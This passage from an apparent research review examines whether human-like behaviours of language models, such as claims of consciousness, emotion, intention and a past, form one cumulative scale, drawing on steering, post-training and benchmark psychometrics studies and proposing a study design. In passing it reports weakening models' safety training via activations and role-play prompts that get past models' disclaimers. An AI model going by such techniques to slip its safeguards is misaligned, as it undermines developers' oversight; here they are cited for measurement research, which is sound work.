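| A push towards human-like talk raises every behaviour | Expected | Expected | Possible, if the push is broad |
| The order changes as the behaviours rise | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Claimed emotion survives the removal of claimed intention | Impossible | Possible | Expected |

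When behaviours change together, this is weaker evidence for a single scale than it looks, because researchers cannot directly adjust the latent variable that the scale would measure. They instead change a prompt, the training data or a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), and any of these changes can affect several separate behaviours at once, as the instructions in the AnthroBench user study did.

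### Steering models towards claims of consciousness

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that self-descriptions change together. The researchers studied Llama 3 8B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, all small open models. Using a published set of 3,096 examples, they found the average difference in activations between affirming and denying consciousness. They then shifted each model's activations in the affirming direction while it wrote, a technique called *steering*. In a separate condition, they weakened the effect of the models' safety training.

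Each model rated itself from 0 to 10 on five traits, answering each question 100 times per condition. These are the averages across the three models:

| Self-rating | Unmodified | Safety training weakened | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.78 | 5.80 | 7.21 |
| Soul | 2.35 | 4.83 | 7.43 |
| Consciousness | 2.31 | 4.61 | 7.17 |
| Sentience | 2.12 | 4.61 | 7.02 |
| Personhood | 1.27 | 4.01 | 6.38 |

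All five ratings rose together, which favours a common factor. The steering targeted claims of consciousness, yet the ratings for personhood and having a soul rose slightly more than the rating for consciousness. If the five claims were unrelated, the consciousness rating should have risen the most.

The size of the increase is less informative because Kim and colleagues chose the steering strength partly by its effect on self-ratings, keeping only settings that raised them by 2 to 7 points on average. This rule guaranteed some increase, although it did not require every trait to change.

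The order did not hold throughout. Agency had the highest average rating in the unmodified models, but after steering, having a soul was rated 0.22 points higher than agency. That gap would matter little by itself, but the individual models differed more than the averages show. Unmodified Llama rated itself higher for having a soul (5.86) than for agency (4.92), while the smaller Gemma did the reverse (1.36 and 2.91). In the larger Gemma, weakening the safety training raised the agency rating from 0.05 to 3.37 but left the other four ratings below 0.4.

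The larger Gemma's result fits the framework of Babel and colleagues, in which agency comes before selfhood, but Llama's ratings don't. Either the items differ in difficulty between models (differential item functioning), or agency belongs to a separate dimension.

These data can produce two perfect Guttman scales that contradict each other. Three models in three conditions give nine rows of average ratings. If a rating of 3 or more counts as a claim, the rows form a perfect scale with agency as the easiest item. If the cut-off is 5, they form another perfect scale, on which agency is harder than consciousness or having a soul. With either cut-off, seven of the nine rows contain all five claims or none, so those seven would fit any order.

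The ratings also cannot show which claims occur in the same reply, because the models answered each question separately.

### Self-presentation or readiness to agree

The common factor may have little to do with how a model presents itself. Kim and colleagues also asked the models about other things, including to what extent a television set experiences emotions and a mountain has free will. They asked 500 people in the United States most of the same questions.

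| What the model or person rated | Unmodified models | Steered models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, the ocean and other non-animal nature | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | – |

After steering, the models rated the minds of machines and mountains about as highly as their own. The factor could be a general tendency to see minds in everything, or a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests.

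Two results count against the explanation that the models simply agreed with every statement. There was little change in ratings of humans or in the models' accuracy on true-or-false questions about what the characters in a story think. A model that agreed with everything would have got the false statements wrong.

The flat ratings for humans are a weak check, though, because steering that pushed every answer towards 7 would produce the same result. Steered ratings of all six targets ended between 6.8 and 7.6, and the rating for humans was already 7.00 before steering. In the larger Gemma, the rating for humans fell from 7.72 to 6.84 as the others rose towards it.

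Steering also increased belief in all 13 items on a list of supernatural and fringe ideas. The list includes astrology and crystal healing, which one can believe in without attributing a mind to anything. This increase is more consistent with a general tendency to agree than with a factor concerned only with minds.

The way the researchers found the steering direction leaves the same ambiguity. *Who Put the I in AI?* objects that a contrast between affirming and denying consciousness captures a disposition to give one kind of self-report. Steering then shows that reports depend on that disposition, without showing that they depend on any inner state. For a scaling test, a further worry is that the direction also includes a general tendency to answer "yes". Asking steered models about non-mental properties that things obviously lack, such as whether a mountain can fly, would be a useful control.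 Kim and colleagues wrote questions about physical properties, such as a robot's durability, but used them to check a separate analysis of the models' activations.

Even an arbitrary shift in activations can alter what a model says about itself. When Maczan steered three models in random directions as a control, the rate of disclaimers hardly changed in two but fell by 25 percentage points in the third, Qwen 2.5 7B. Maczan had no confirmed explanation.

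A change in self-reports can also come from a variable that isn't about human-likeness. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the researchers steered internal features of Llama 3.3 70B related to deception and role-play. Turning these features down made the model report experience almost every time, and turning them up made it deny experience again. The result extends steering to a larger model, but it concerns only one kind of claim, so it cannot test whether different claims follow an order.

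Ratings given on request also differ from spontaneous behaviour. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports tests of a small version of OLMo 2, an open assistant model. When asked whether it was conscious, the model said no in 23 of 25 replies. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25, with walks by a river and waking to birdsong. A questionnaire alone would record the denials of an inner life but miss the body and past described in the diaries. Asking for a diary entry encourages fiction, so this is weak evidence about ordinary conversation, but it is a good reason not to substitute direct questions for coding free text.

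### Training that moves claims apart

Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, gives a broader test than steering. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 open models before and after post-training. Its questionnaire has two scales, each scored from 0 to 1. One covers a pleasant inner life, with items such as "even little things can make me happy". The other covers distress, loss of control and risky ambitions, with items such as "my emotions get out of control".

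Post-training raised the pleasant scale in 62 of the 67 models, by 0.20 on average, but raised the distress scale by only 0.04 on average. Individual distress scores rose by as much as 0.41 and fell by as much as 0.39, from 0.47 to 0.08 in one 35-billion-parameter model. If one latent variable drove both scales, the average rise in distress could be this small only if distress were so hard to claim that its scores stayed near zero, which they did not.

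These results are a problem for any scale that treats "claims an emotion" as a single item. A developer can train a model to claim contentment and deny anxiety, so two models with the same score on that item may express very different feelings.

The split also shows how a strong general factor can hide separate parts. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), an earlier analysis of 50 models, found that one component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in scores on 45 questionnaires and a second explained 12.0 per cent. Plisiecki and colleagues reanalysed the data, divided the general component into the two scales, and confirmed the division with newly written items. They report that the two scales are entangled in models before post-training and separate during it. The number of dimensions may therefore depend on how developers train their models, and a scale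 that fits one generation of models may not fit later ones.

In Maczan's data, the same behaviours shift together under one change but diverge under another. The table below extends the earlier comparison to the same eight models before post-training.

| | Before post-training | After, without chat template | After, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
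| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

All three behaviours rise from the first column to the second, but the chat template breaks this pattern, as the last column shows. The first two columns alone might have suggested a single factor behind all three. Maczan could also increase claims of experience directly by steering two of the three models tested, but not Qwen, which produced too few such claims to identify a clear direction.

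The stages of post-training can also have different effects. *Who Put the I in AI?* followed OLMo 2 through its published training stages. Training on example dialogues made first-person talk as an AI the default, and later training on preferred answers suppressed claims to an inner life. First-person speech can therefore become common without claims to an inner life becoming common too. This fits a cumulative scale with first-person speech at the bottom, but the same pattern would appear if the behaviours were separate.

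In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models to express each of 15 values, such as empathy, honesty and humour. They also instructed the trained models to express the value, then measured the 14 AnthroBench behaviours. Training for any of the values increased empathy and validation. Training for empathy also increased claims of emotion and sentience. Training one Mistral model for humour made it claim shared experiences and a physical form more often.

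Expressed desires instead fell for all 15 values when Arora and colleagues combined the results for the eight models. They attribute this to the high rate of expressed desires in the original models. A high starting rate would explain why desires did not increase, but it does not explain a decrease well. If one latent variable had risen, desires should have stayed level or risen with empathy and validation.

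This is good evidence against a single underlying dimension, but it has limitations. The combined figures do not show which behaviours appeared in the same reply, and one judge model did all the labelling. The training also targeted values, which are broader than a single claim about the self. Ishikawa and Ikeda's experiment came closer to training self-claims, but it rewarded several kinds together, so it does not show that one leads to another.

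### Removing human-like language

Studies that suppress human-like language could provide the harsher test by removing one behaviour and measuring the others. But most were designed to reduce human-likeness as a whole, and they measure it that way.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, scored text by how much more probable it was under GPT-2, an older model, after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one, and the average score fell. They used a single score because features such as pronouns, pleasantries and opinions often occur together and are hard to separate. But we cannot tell from a single score whether all these features declined or whether most of the change came from dropping "Happy to help!"

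Editing text by hand shows more closely which behaviours can be separated. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), 350 people rewrote chatbot replies to make them less human-like, and the researchers sorted the edits into 28 types. Some edits remove several behaviours at once. Deleting "I'm sorry", for example, removes an expression of emotion, empathy and a sense of self. Other edits remove one behaviour but leave another. One participant changed a claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years. The edited reply identified the chatbot as an AI but still gave it a past.

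These edits show what English allows, not what a model tends to produce. The study involved no retraining, so it cannot show whether training a chatbot to stop apologising would also change how often it claims to have a past. Karami and colleagues found that role-playing prompts were particularly effective at getting past a model's disclaimers and drawing out more human-like language. This suggests training a model to deny human traits can leave its ability to claim them largely intact.

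*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with and without seven style rules, including bans on first-person speech, emotional wording, hedging and pleasantries, and counted several kinds of wording separately. Across 780 short conversations about software, human-like markers fell from 1,233 without the rules to 33 with them. First-person wording fell from 735 to 1, emotional wording from 119 to 0 and pleasantries from 78 to 0. Hedging fell by a smaller proportion, from 116 to 23, although some of the remaining cases were ordinary technical statements about what code "could" do.

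All seven rules applied at once, so the joint fall doesn't show whether the behaviours depend on one another. The rules also didn't cover claimed intentions and self-awareness, two of the behaviours that matter most for the proposed levels. It would be much more informative to ban only first-person speech. If emotional wording disappeared too, the two would be linked, at least in that model. The researcher would have to count feelings expressed without a first-person pronoun, because otherwise grammar alone could produce the link.

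## Language models as respondents: benchmark evidence and study design

Researchers already use scaling methods on language models, but mostly to measure ability. Each model is a respondent, each benchmark question is an item, and a correct answer scores 1. One latent variable is often good enough for ranking models on a single benchmark, but the evidence that questions keep a fixed order of difficulty is weaker. A study of human-like behaviours would also have to deal with developers deliberately encouraging some of these behaviours and suppressing others, a problem that ability tests mostly avoid.

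### One dimension as a working assumption

A benchmark's main result is usually the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Truong and colleagues show that treating this share as a complete summary of ability implies the Rasch model, provided that the answers are locally independent. Suppose two models have the same total, but one solved question A and the other solved question B. If the total contains all the information about ability, knowing which of the two questions a model solved adds nothing to the estimate of its ability. The odds of solving A must therefore be a fixed multiple of the odds of solving B at every level of ability. Only the Rasch model, whose curves are all equally steep, has this property.

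Under the Rasch model, no two questions should be negatively correlated. Truong and colleagues used violations of this rule to look for faulty questions in nine benchmarks, with between 40 and 91 models as respondents. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and found real defects in as many as 42 of them. Some defects were in the grading, such as software that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" for one arithmetic problem.

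The method's success is only weak evidence for a single dimension. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that correlations also stay positive when a test measures several abilities that tend to go together. Correlations can be positive even if the questions don't keep a fixed order.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, looked for faulty questions with a relative of the H coefficient. For each pair of questions, they fitted the curve that never falls and best predicts the answers to one question from the answers to the other, then calculated how much of the variance it explained. A question's coefficient is the average over all its pairs. On three AI benchmarks, a random faulty question looked more suspicious on this coefficient than a random sound one 86 to 91 per cent of the time. When they repeated the test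 on samples of 50 models and 200 questions, the new coefficient had the best average rank of more than 100 statistics, at 13, while the H of a single item had an average rank of 35.

The new coefficient is good at finding faults, but it is not a good test of cumulative order. For positively related yes-or-no items, it equals the squared correlation, which is low whenever one item is much rarer than the other. In the invented replies used earlier, claiming a body and using "I" have an H of 1 but a correlation of 0.09, so the new coefficient is below 0.01. A researcher who used it to screen human-like behaviours would tend to discard the rare ones, even if they fitted the order perfectly.

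Hardy and colleagues also give a reason to expect one dimension. Language models all learn by predicting internet text, and the researchers hypothesise that this shared objective matters more than anything later training adds. Their support is indirect. The coefficient worked well on questions from five subjects, including chemistry and US foreign policy, in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But it could also have worked if models' abilities in those subjects were merely correlated. The researchers warn that the method will flag too many sound questions when a test has several strong dimensions.

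Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that fits the hypothesis less well. They fitted two-parameter item response models to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then used the results to choose the most informative questions for each new model. Using a separate latent variable for each benchmark worked better than using one for all six. However, it also worked better than multidimensional models, so the finding may reflect the limits of estimating from 102 models more than the true number of abilities.

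### A near-cumulative order on four benchmarks

*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit assumption of a cumulative order. It uses the answers of only six models to shrink a benchmark to a small set of representative questions. Part of its mathematical justification assumes that the questions have a single order of difficulty, and that a model usually solves the questions below its level and fails those above it. The paper identifies the error-free version of this assumption as a Guttman scale and the probabilistic version as Mokken's monotone homogeneity model. In the error-free version, two models with equal accuracy solve exactly the same questions.

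They checked the assumption by plotting the success rates of 20 models on each of four benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two tests of common-sense reasoning, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Each model's success rate was high on the easiest questions, dropped around a certain level of difficulty and stayed low on harder questions. The drop came at a higher level of difficulty for stronger models, and the same ordering of questions by difficulty broadly fit all 20.

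The plots are reasonable evidence of a rough shared order, but a lenient test of it. The curves would fall even if the questions were otherwise unrelated, as long as some were harder for every model. The trend lines are moving averages, which hide reversals between questions of similar difficulty. Huang and colleagues argue that a second ability would produce models with equal scores that solve entirely different questions. That would happen only in an extreme case, because two correlated abilities would produce much smaller differences. ZipBench also describes each question with five numbers when choosing questions to keep, which suggests that difficulty alone leaves out something useful.

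Huang and colleagues accept that some benchmarks cannot have a single dimension. If half the questions test language and half test mathematics, two models with opposite strengths can get the same total. ZipBench therefore shrinks each official metric of a benchmark separately.

### Whether the order survives translation

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests the order more strictly. The researchers gave 102 open models 250 mathematical word problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 models 400 MMLU questions in each of seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted item response models separately for each language and compared the results.

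| | Word problems | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between languages on difficulty (Kendall's W) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Agreement between languages on discrimination (Kendall's W) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Questions with differential functioning relative to English | 48% | 32% |

The MMLU ranges cover six subject areas. Kendall's W is 1 when the questions rank in the same order in every language. If the rankings were unrelated, it would average about 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven, so the agreement on discrimination is close to chance in some cases. The agreement on difficulty is much higher but far from complete. The order of the word problems correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian, but at only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

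To test individual questions, Dhar and colleagues first adjusted for overall differences in difficulty between languages, using the questions with the most stable ranks as fixed reference points. They then looked for questions whose difficulty still differed from the English version. For those questions, the difference was typically large enough to change a model's chance of success by about 38 percentage points.

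The ranking of the models changed much less across languages than the order of the questions did. When the researchers chose half the word problems using results in one language, those problems ranked new models in another language almost as the full test did, with a typical correlation of 0.95. A benchmark can therefore rank models reliably even when its questions change order. But preserving a ranking is easy, since a random half of the word problems reproduces the full ranking within a language with a correlation of about 0.96.

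Human-like behaviours will probably vary more across languages than these questions do. A word problem has the same answer in Telugu and in English, but a claim about oneself also depends on grammar and conventions of politeness. Even on MMLU, question difficulty was less consistent across languages in business, the humanities and social sciences than in science and medicine. An order found in English conversations would therefore need to be tested in each new language.

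### Why abilities are a poor guide to self-presentation

Developers want models to do better on almost every benchmark, so their efforts tend to raise abilities together, but they have no such reason to raise all human-like behaviours together. One company can train an assistant to be warm but never to claim a childhood, while another sells a companion that does both. Hardy and colleagues' argument from shared training is therefore much less convincing for human-like behaviours. A model that has learned to predict internet text can claim feelings, a body and a past, because people often describe theirs online. How often it makes these claims depends heavily on later training, which differs between companies.

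Specialised training can make models' results depart from what a single common dimension would predict, even in tests of ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Six of the models were reward models, which developers train to score other models' replies. Relative to their overall level, these six did better on tests of which reply people prefer and worse on multiple-choice mathematics. The departures were modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 of the standard deviation between models. Training that rewards some self-descriptions and penalises others could have a larger effect, because it targets the measured behaviours directly.

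In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 157 self-report questionnaire items, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Most models' answers described them as fair, agreeable and emotionally stable, and rejected statements favouring dominance or cruelty. Shao and colleagues call this shared pattern "alignment-shaped", meaning that it probably comes from training models to behave acceptably.

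The share of unanswered items varied much more. The researchers recorded an item as unanswered if a model gave no usable answer in five attempts. This happened for 2 per cent of items with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 17 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Kimi K2 left 34 per cent unanswered in English but only 6 per cent in Chinese. Across all the models, 27 per cent of answers about emotional stability were missing, compared with less than 4 per cent for dominance and sadistic impulses.

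Differences like these could come from a company's choices about how a model should discuss itself or from formatting failures, which the researchers counted in the same category. Scoring a missing answer as 0 would wrongly treat it as a denial, and DeepSeek-V3.2 might then appear to make fewer human-like claims only because it answered fewer questions.

An item that does not fit also means something different in benchmark research than in a study of human-like behaviours. Land and Bikel looked for benchmark questions on which stronger models agreed with the official answer less often. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95 per cent had a wrong answer key, judging by labels from GPT-5.4. In a study of human-like behaviours, disclaimers might likewise be less common in models that score higher on the scale, but there is no answer key to correct, so the pattern would be a finding about disclaimers.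 Benchmark designers can reasonably delete a question with a wrong answer key, but a researcher who deletes a correctly labelled behaviour because it breaks the expected order is deleting evidence against the scale.

### Models, conversations or replies

Researchers have to decide what counts as one respondent before applying any of these methods to human-like behaviours, because that choice changes what the result means.

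| Respondent | What a cumulative scale would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models that make the rarer claims also make the commoner ones | Models are few and closely related |
| Conversation | Conversations with a rarer claim also contain the commoner ones | Conversations share models, prompts and topics |
| Reply | Single replies with a rarer claim also contain the commoner ones | One reply may have little room for several behaviours |

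Behaviours can form a scale across models without forming one across conversations. Suppose one model claims to have emotions in 30 per cent of its conversations and to have a past in 10 per cent, while a second model makes these claims in 10 per cent and 3 per cent. The first model makes both claims more often. But the two claims might never occur in the same conversation, and then the behaviours would not form a scale across conversations.

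The conversation is usually the best unit of analysis for testing whether behaviours accumulate, because it gives a model time to show several of them and is what a user experiences. A regulator comparing products also needs results for whole models, which are harder to obtain.

One obstacle is that benchmark studies often include fewer than 100 models, many with similar training data and designs, as Truong and colleagues point out. Their search for faulty questions worked better with more models and more developers, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. This is a sensible starting point for a study of human-like behaviours, though such a study may need more models.

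Related models add less information than their number suggests. For *n* respondents in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *r* within each group, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 60 models come from ten families of six, and the correlation within each family is 0.6, they provide about as much information as 15 unrelated models. The formula also applies to conversations. If a researcher collects 2,000 conversations by using each of 100 prompts 20 times, and the correlation between conversations with the same prompt is 0.3, the effective sample size is about 300.

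Land and Bikel dealt with related models by leaving out near-duplicates, so that no two of their 114 models had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. In a study of human-like behaviours, this rule could exclude one of two unrelated assistants because both validate every user and do little else, although their similarity is a result worth keeping. Selecting models by developer and base model would avoid this problem.

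Models are also awkward to score because they show a behaviour at some rate rather than simply having or lacking it. If a researcher scores 1 whenever a behaviour appears at least once, the item gets easier as the number of conversations grows. A behaviour with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each conversation has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 conversations, and is almost certain to appear in 1,000. It is better to score each conversation separately and use a statistical model to estimate each language model's level from those scores.

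### How pooling can create a scale

Combining different kinds of conversation can make unrelated behaviours pass a scaling test. Suppose a model claims intentions in 10 per cent of conversations about practical tasks and emotions in 5 per cent. In companion conversations, it claims intentions in 60 per cent and emotions in 50 per cent. The two claims are independent within each kind of conversation.

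| | Task talk | Companion talk | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Claim an intention | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Claim an emotion | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Emotion without intention | 45 | 200 | 245 |
| Expected by chance | 45 | 200 | 357.5 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The pooled H exceeds the usual minimum of 0.3, although the two claims don't form a scale in either context. Both claims are common in companion talk and rare in task talk, so they occur together more often than expected from the pooled percentages.

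The result also depends on the mix of conversations. H is 0.25 when companion talk makes up 10 per cent of them, 0.34 at 30 per cent and 0.10 at 90 per cent. The same model could therefore pass on one platform and fail on another, even if it behaves the same way in each kind of conversation on both platforms.

The kind of conversation can statistically serve as the scale's latent variable, but it describes what people are using the chatbot for. A total score based on it would rank two identical models by how many of their users wanted company. Both claims are more common in companion talk than in task talk, intention is the more common claim in both kinds of conversation, and the two claims are independent within each kind. The pooled data therefore satisfy even Mokken's stricter model, and no test that ignores context could reveal this problem.

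The solution is to calculate the expected errors within each context before adding them up. Here that gives 45 + 200 = 245 expected errors, the same as the observed number, so the within-context H is 0. The researcher can hold the model and the prompt constant in the same way.

Holding too much constant instead lowers H, which falls to zero when all the conversations in a group are equally human-like. Within each context, the chatbot's human-likeness therefore needs to vary for reasons other than the topic. Researchers can include both cautious assistants and companion apps, and can give the same model plain instructions in some conversations and warm ones in others.

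### A study that could test the order

The following design would test for a cumulative scale while avoiding most of these problems.

1. Define the items so that none contains another. A claimed emotion should not automatically count as a claimed intention, and first-person pronouns should stay out of the main scale. Some sentences will still support two labels, so coders should mark the words behind each label. The researcher can then repeat the analysis without the overlaps.

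2. Vary the contexts and give every behaviour a chance to appear in each. All the models should receive the same prompts, including prompts that invite the rarer claims, whatever they have already said. Hofmann and colleagues' method of choosing each question in the light of earlier answers would be unsuitable here, because it relies on the item difficulties that the study is trying to establish.

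3. Use a separate judge model for each behaviour, and don't show it the other labels. Several people should check a sample with many rare claims, so that the researcher can estimate each judge's errors. Refusals to answer a direct question need their own code.

4. Set aside some of the data before looking for an order. The researcher should reserve whole developers and whole languages, since a random selection of replies would put the same models in both parts. The remaining data can then determine the order of the behaviours and any cut-offs. The researcher should publish these, together with the rules for interpreting the results, before opening the reserved data.

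5. Estimate H within contexts and use multilevel models, which separate the variation between developers, models, prompts and conversations. To find the margin of error, the researcher can repeatedly resample whole developers and whole prompts. Resampling single replies would treat related data as independent and make the estimates look too precise.

6. Fit the rival explanations to the same data, including separate factors, a general factor with specific ones, and distinct classes of conversation. The fairest comparison is how well each model predicts the behaviours in conversations from the reserved developers. Extra flexibility then helps only if it captures something that carries over.

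7. Test the published order on the reserved developers and languages, and later on new releases. For each pair of behaviours, the researcher should check for reversals at low, middle and high levels of human-likeness.

Comparing languages in the last step will be difficult with only 12 behaviours. Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of their questions, about 60 word problems, as fixed reference points. A quarter of 12 is three, so one unstable reference behaviour could distort the whole comparison. The researcher should repeat the test with different reference behaviours.

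The number of conversations the study needs will depend largely on the rare behaviours. A conversation helps to order two behaviours only if it contains exactly one of them. If intentions occur in 10 per cent of conversations and emotions in 5 per cent, independently, about 420 unrelated conversations give an 80 per cent chance of detecting which is more common. For claims that occur in 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, it takes about 4,500. The study needs this many conversations at each level where the researcher tests the order, and more if the conversations share prompts or models.

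### Results for and against one scale

The researcher should decide in advance what would count as success. The thresholds below are one reasonable choice.

| Test | For one cumulative scale | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| H within contexts | The whole confidence interval is above 0.3, and no pair of behaviours is negative | H is near zero within contexts, even if the pooled figure is high |
| Order at different levels | The data rule out any reversal larger than 5 percentage points | At least one pair clearly reverses by more than that |
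| Rival models | One latent variable predicts the reserved conversations about as well as the alternatives | Separate factors or classes predict them clearly better |
| New developers and languages | The published order holds | The order changes from one developer or language to another |

All four tests must support the claim of one cumulative scale, because each checks a different way the claim could be wrong. For example, a high H within contexts would not make up for an order that reverses among the most human-like chatbots.

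Mixed results would support narrower claims. If one latent variable predicts the behaviours well but their order changes, a total score would be useful only for ranking conversations. If emotional claims and claims to autonomy pass the tests separately but fail them when combined, there are two scales. If the order holds only for one company's models, the most likely explanation is that company's training.

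A study can also be inconclusive. Suppose that, among the most human-like conversations, intentions are an estimated 2 percentage points more common than emotions, with a confidence interval from 12 points more to 8 points less. The researcher has not found a reversal, but has not ruled out one of more than 5 points either. That result should count as neither a success nor a failure, and the remedy is to collect more conversations at that level.

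## What evaluations gain from one scale and lose without it

Ranking chatbots requires less of a scale than inferring one behaviour from another. A set of behaviours can be good enough for an evaluator who only wants a ranking, but useless to a regulator who wants to conclude that a chatbot that claims no emotions also never claims a childhood.

| Use | What it needs | What goes wrong without it |
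|---|---|---|
| Rank models by their totals | One dimension, plus equal discrimination if a plain count is to use all the information | The ranking mixes several traits |
| Infer from a total which behaviours a model shows | An invariant order with few exceptions | Equal totals hide different behaviours |
| Use short adaptive tests | One dimension and local independence | The test gives a quick estimate of a mixture |
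| Compare models tested on different items | One dimension, and items that work the same way for both models | Differences between items look like differences between models |
| Set a single limit | An invariant order that is also the order of harm | The limit allows harmful behaviour and bans milder behaviour |
| Infer from a missing mild behaviour that a stronger one is missing too | Almost no Guttman errors | Screening misses many of the stronger claims |

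### Equal totals, different risks

Suppose two models each show three of the behaviours in AnthroBench.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1 | 1 |
| Empathy | 1 | 0 |
| Validation | 1 | 0 |
| Claimed sentience | 0 | 1 |
| Claimed friendship with the user | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

On a perfect cumulative scale, two models that show the same number of behaviours must show the same ones. Without a fixed order, three behaviours out of five could be any of ten combinations, and seven out of AnthroBench's 14 could be any of 3,432.

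Model B looks more worrying, but Model A is not harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues consider pronouns relatively innocuous. They cite evidence that claims of inner states may make people rely too much on a model, that expressions of empathy and attachment may foster dependence, and that affirming false beliefs can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. A developer would therefore test how Model A responds to users with delusions, and train Model B to stop making claims about itself. The total of three doesn't help the developer choose between these steps.

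Safety researchers have found the same problem in HarmBench, which seems to measure something much narrower. It tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items, holding back a fifth of the results to test predictions. Their best statistical model with one latent variable gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72 per cent. A model with three latent variables, covering direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, gave them about 77 per cent.

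The researchers held out individual results rather than whole language models, so the comparison does not show that the same three variables would work for a new developer's models. It is still good evidence against treating the HarmBench score as one trait. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety, but they do not accept that a model with a higher score is safer in any particular respect.

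Adding up scores can even hide a change. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Making a model refuse more requests of every kind would raise one score and lower the other, and the average might hardly move. Human-like behaviours can also move in opposite directions, as self-reference and claimed feelings did in Maczan's tests.

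A plain count also assumes that all the behaviours have the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on their eight benchmarks and rejected it on every one. Within each benchmark, discriminations varied about tenfold. If human-like behaviours vary as much and reflect a single dimension, a count will still rank models roughly, but a weighted total will rank them more accurately.

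### Shorter tests and different tests

On a perfect cumulative scale, 14 behaviours can produce only 15 patterns, one for each possible number of behaviours shown. An evaluator could find the right pattern with four checks, by starting near the middle of the scale and halving the remaining range each time. Without any order, 14 behaviours can produce 16,384 patterns, and the evaluator has to check all 14 behaviours.

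AnthroBench's judge models made 561,600 ratings for each chatbot. If the 13 behaviours they labelled formed a perfect cumulative scale, four checks per reply would be enough, which would cut the number of ratings by 69 per cent.

Real scales have exceptions, so adaptive tests use an item response model instead of simple halving. After each result, the software updates its estimate of the respondent's level and picks the most informative item for that level. Hofmann and colleagues did this with ability benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items chosen this way could replace several of the safety benchmarks, at 1 to 3 per cent of the cost. The method does not need items to discriminate equally, and it saves effort partly by choosing those that discriminate best.

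Adaptive testing with a single score needs one dimension, and the success of a short test isn't evidence that one exists. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single latent variable to each benchmark, including a shorter version of HarmBench. A short test can accurately reproduce a benchmark's score even if that score mixes several traits, because the short test mixes them too. An adaptive test of human-like behaviour might start with a few questions about emotions, estimate a low level and stop before reaching claims to autonomy.

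Adaptive tests also need good estimates for each item, which are hard to get with so few language models to test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and compared estimates for AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests. The 25 questions that seemed to discriminate best in one half kept only 28 per cent of that discrimination in the other. The figure rose to 68 per cent when they added assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards typical values. Rare human-like claims would probably be harder to calibrate than AdvBench questions.

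A calibrated scale also lets evaluators compare models tested on different items. Suppose that, on a Rasch scale, claimed intention has a difficulty of 0.5 and claimed emotion a difficulty of 1. An office assistant claims an intention in half of its conversations, and a companion app, tested by somebody else, claims an emotion in half of its conversations. If each product's level is the same across its conversations, the assistant is at 0.5 and the companion at 1, so the companion is more human-like.

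Differential item functioning would undermine this conclusion. If claimed emotion has a difficulty of only 0 for companions, the companion is at level 0, below the assistant. The evaluators would have ranked the two backwards, and they could not discover the mistake without shared items. Evaluators who want to compare results should therefore share several items and check that these work the same way for both kinds of product.

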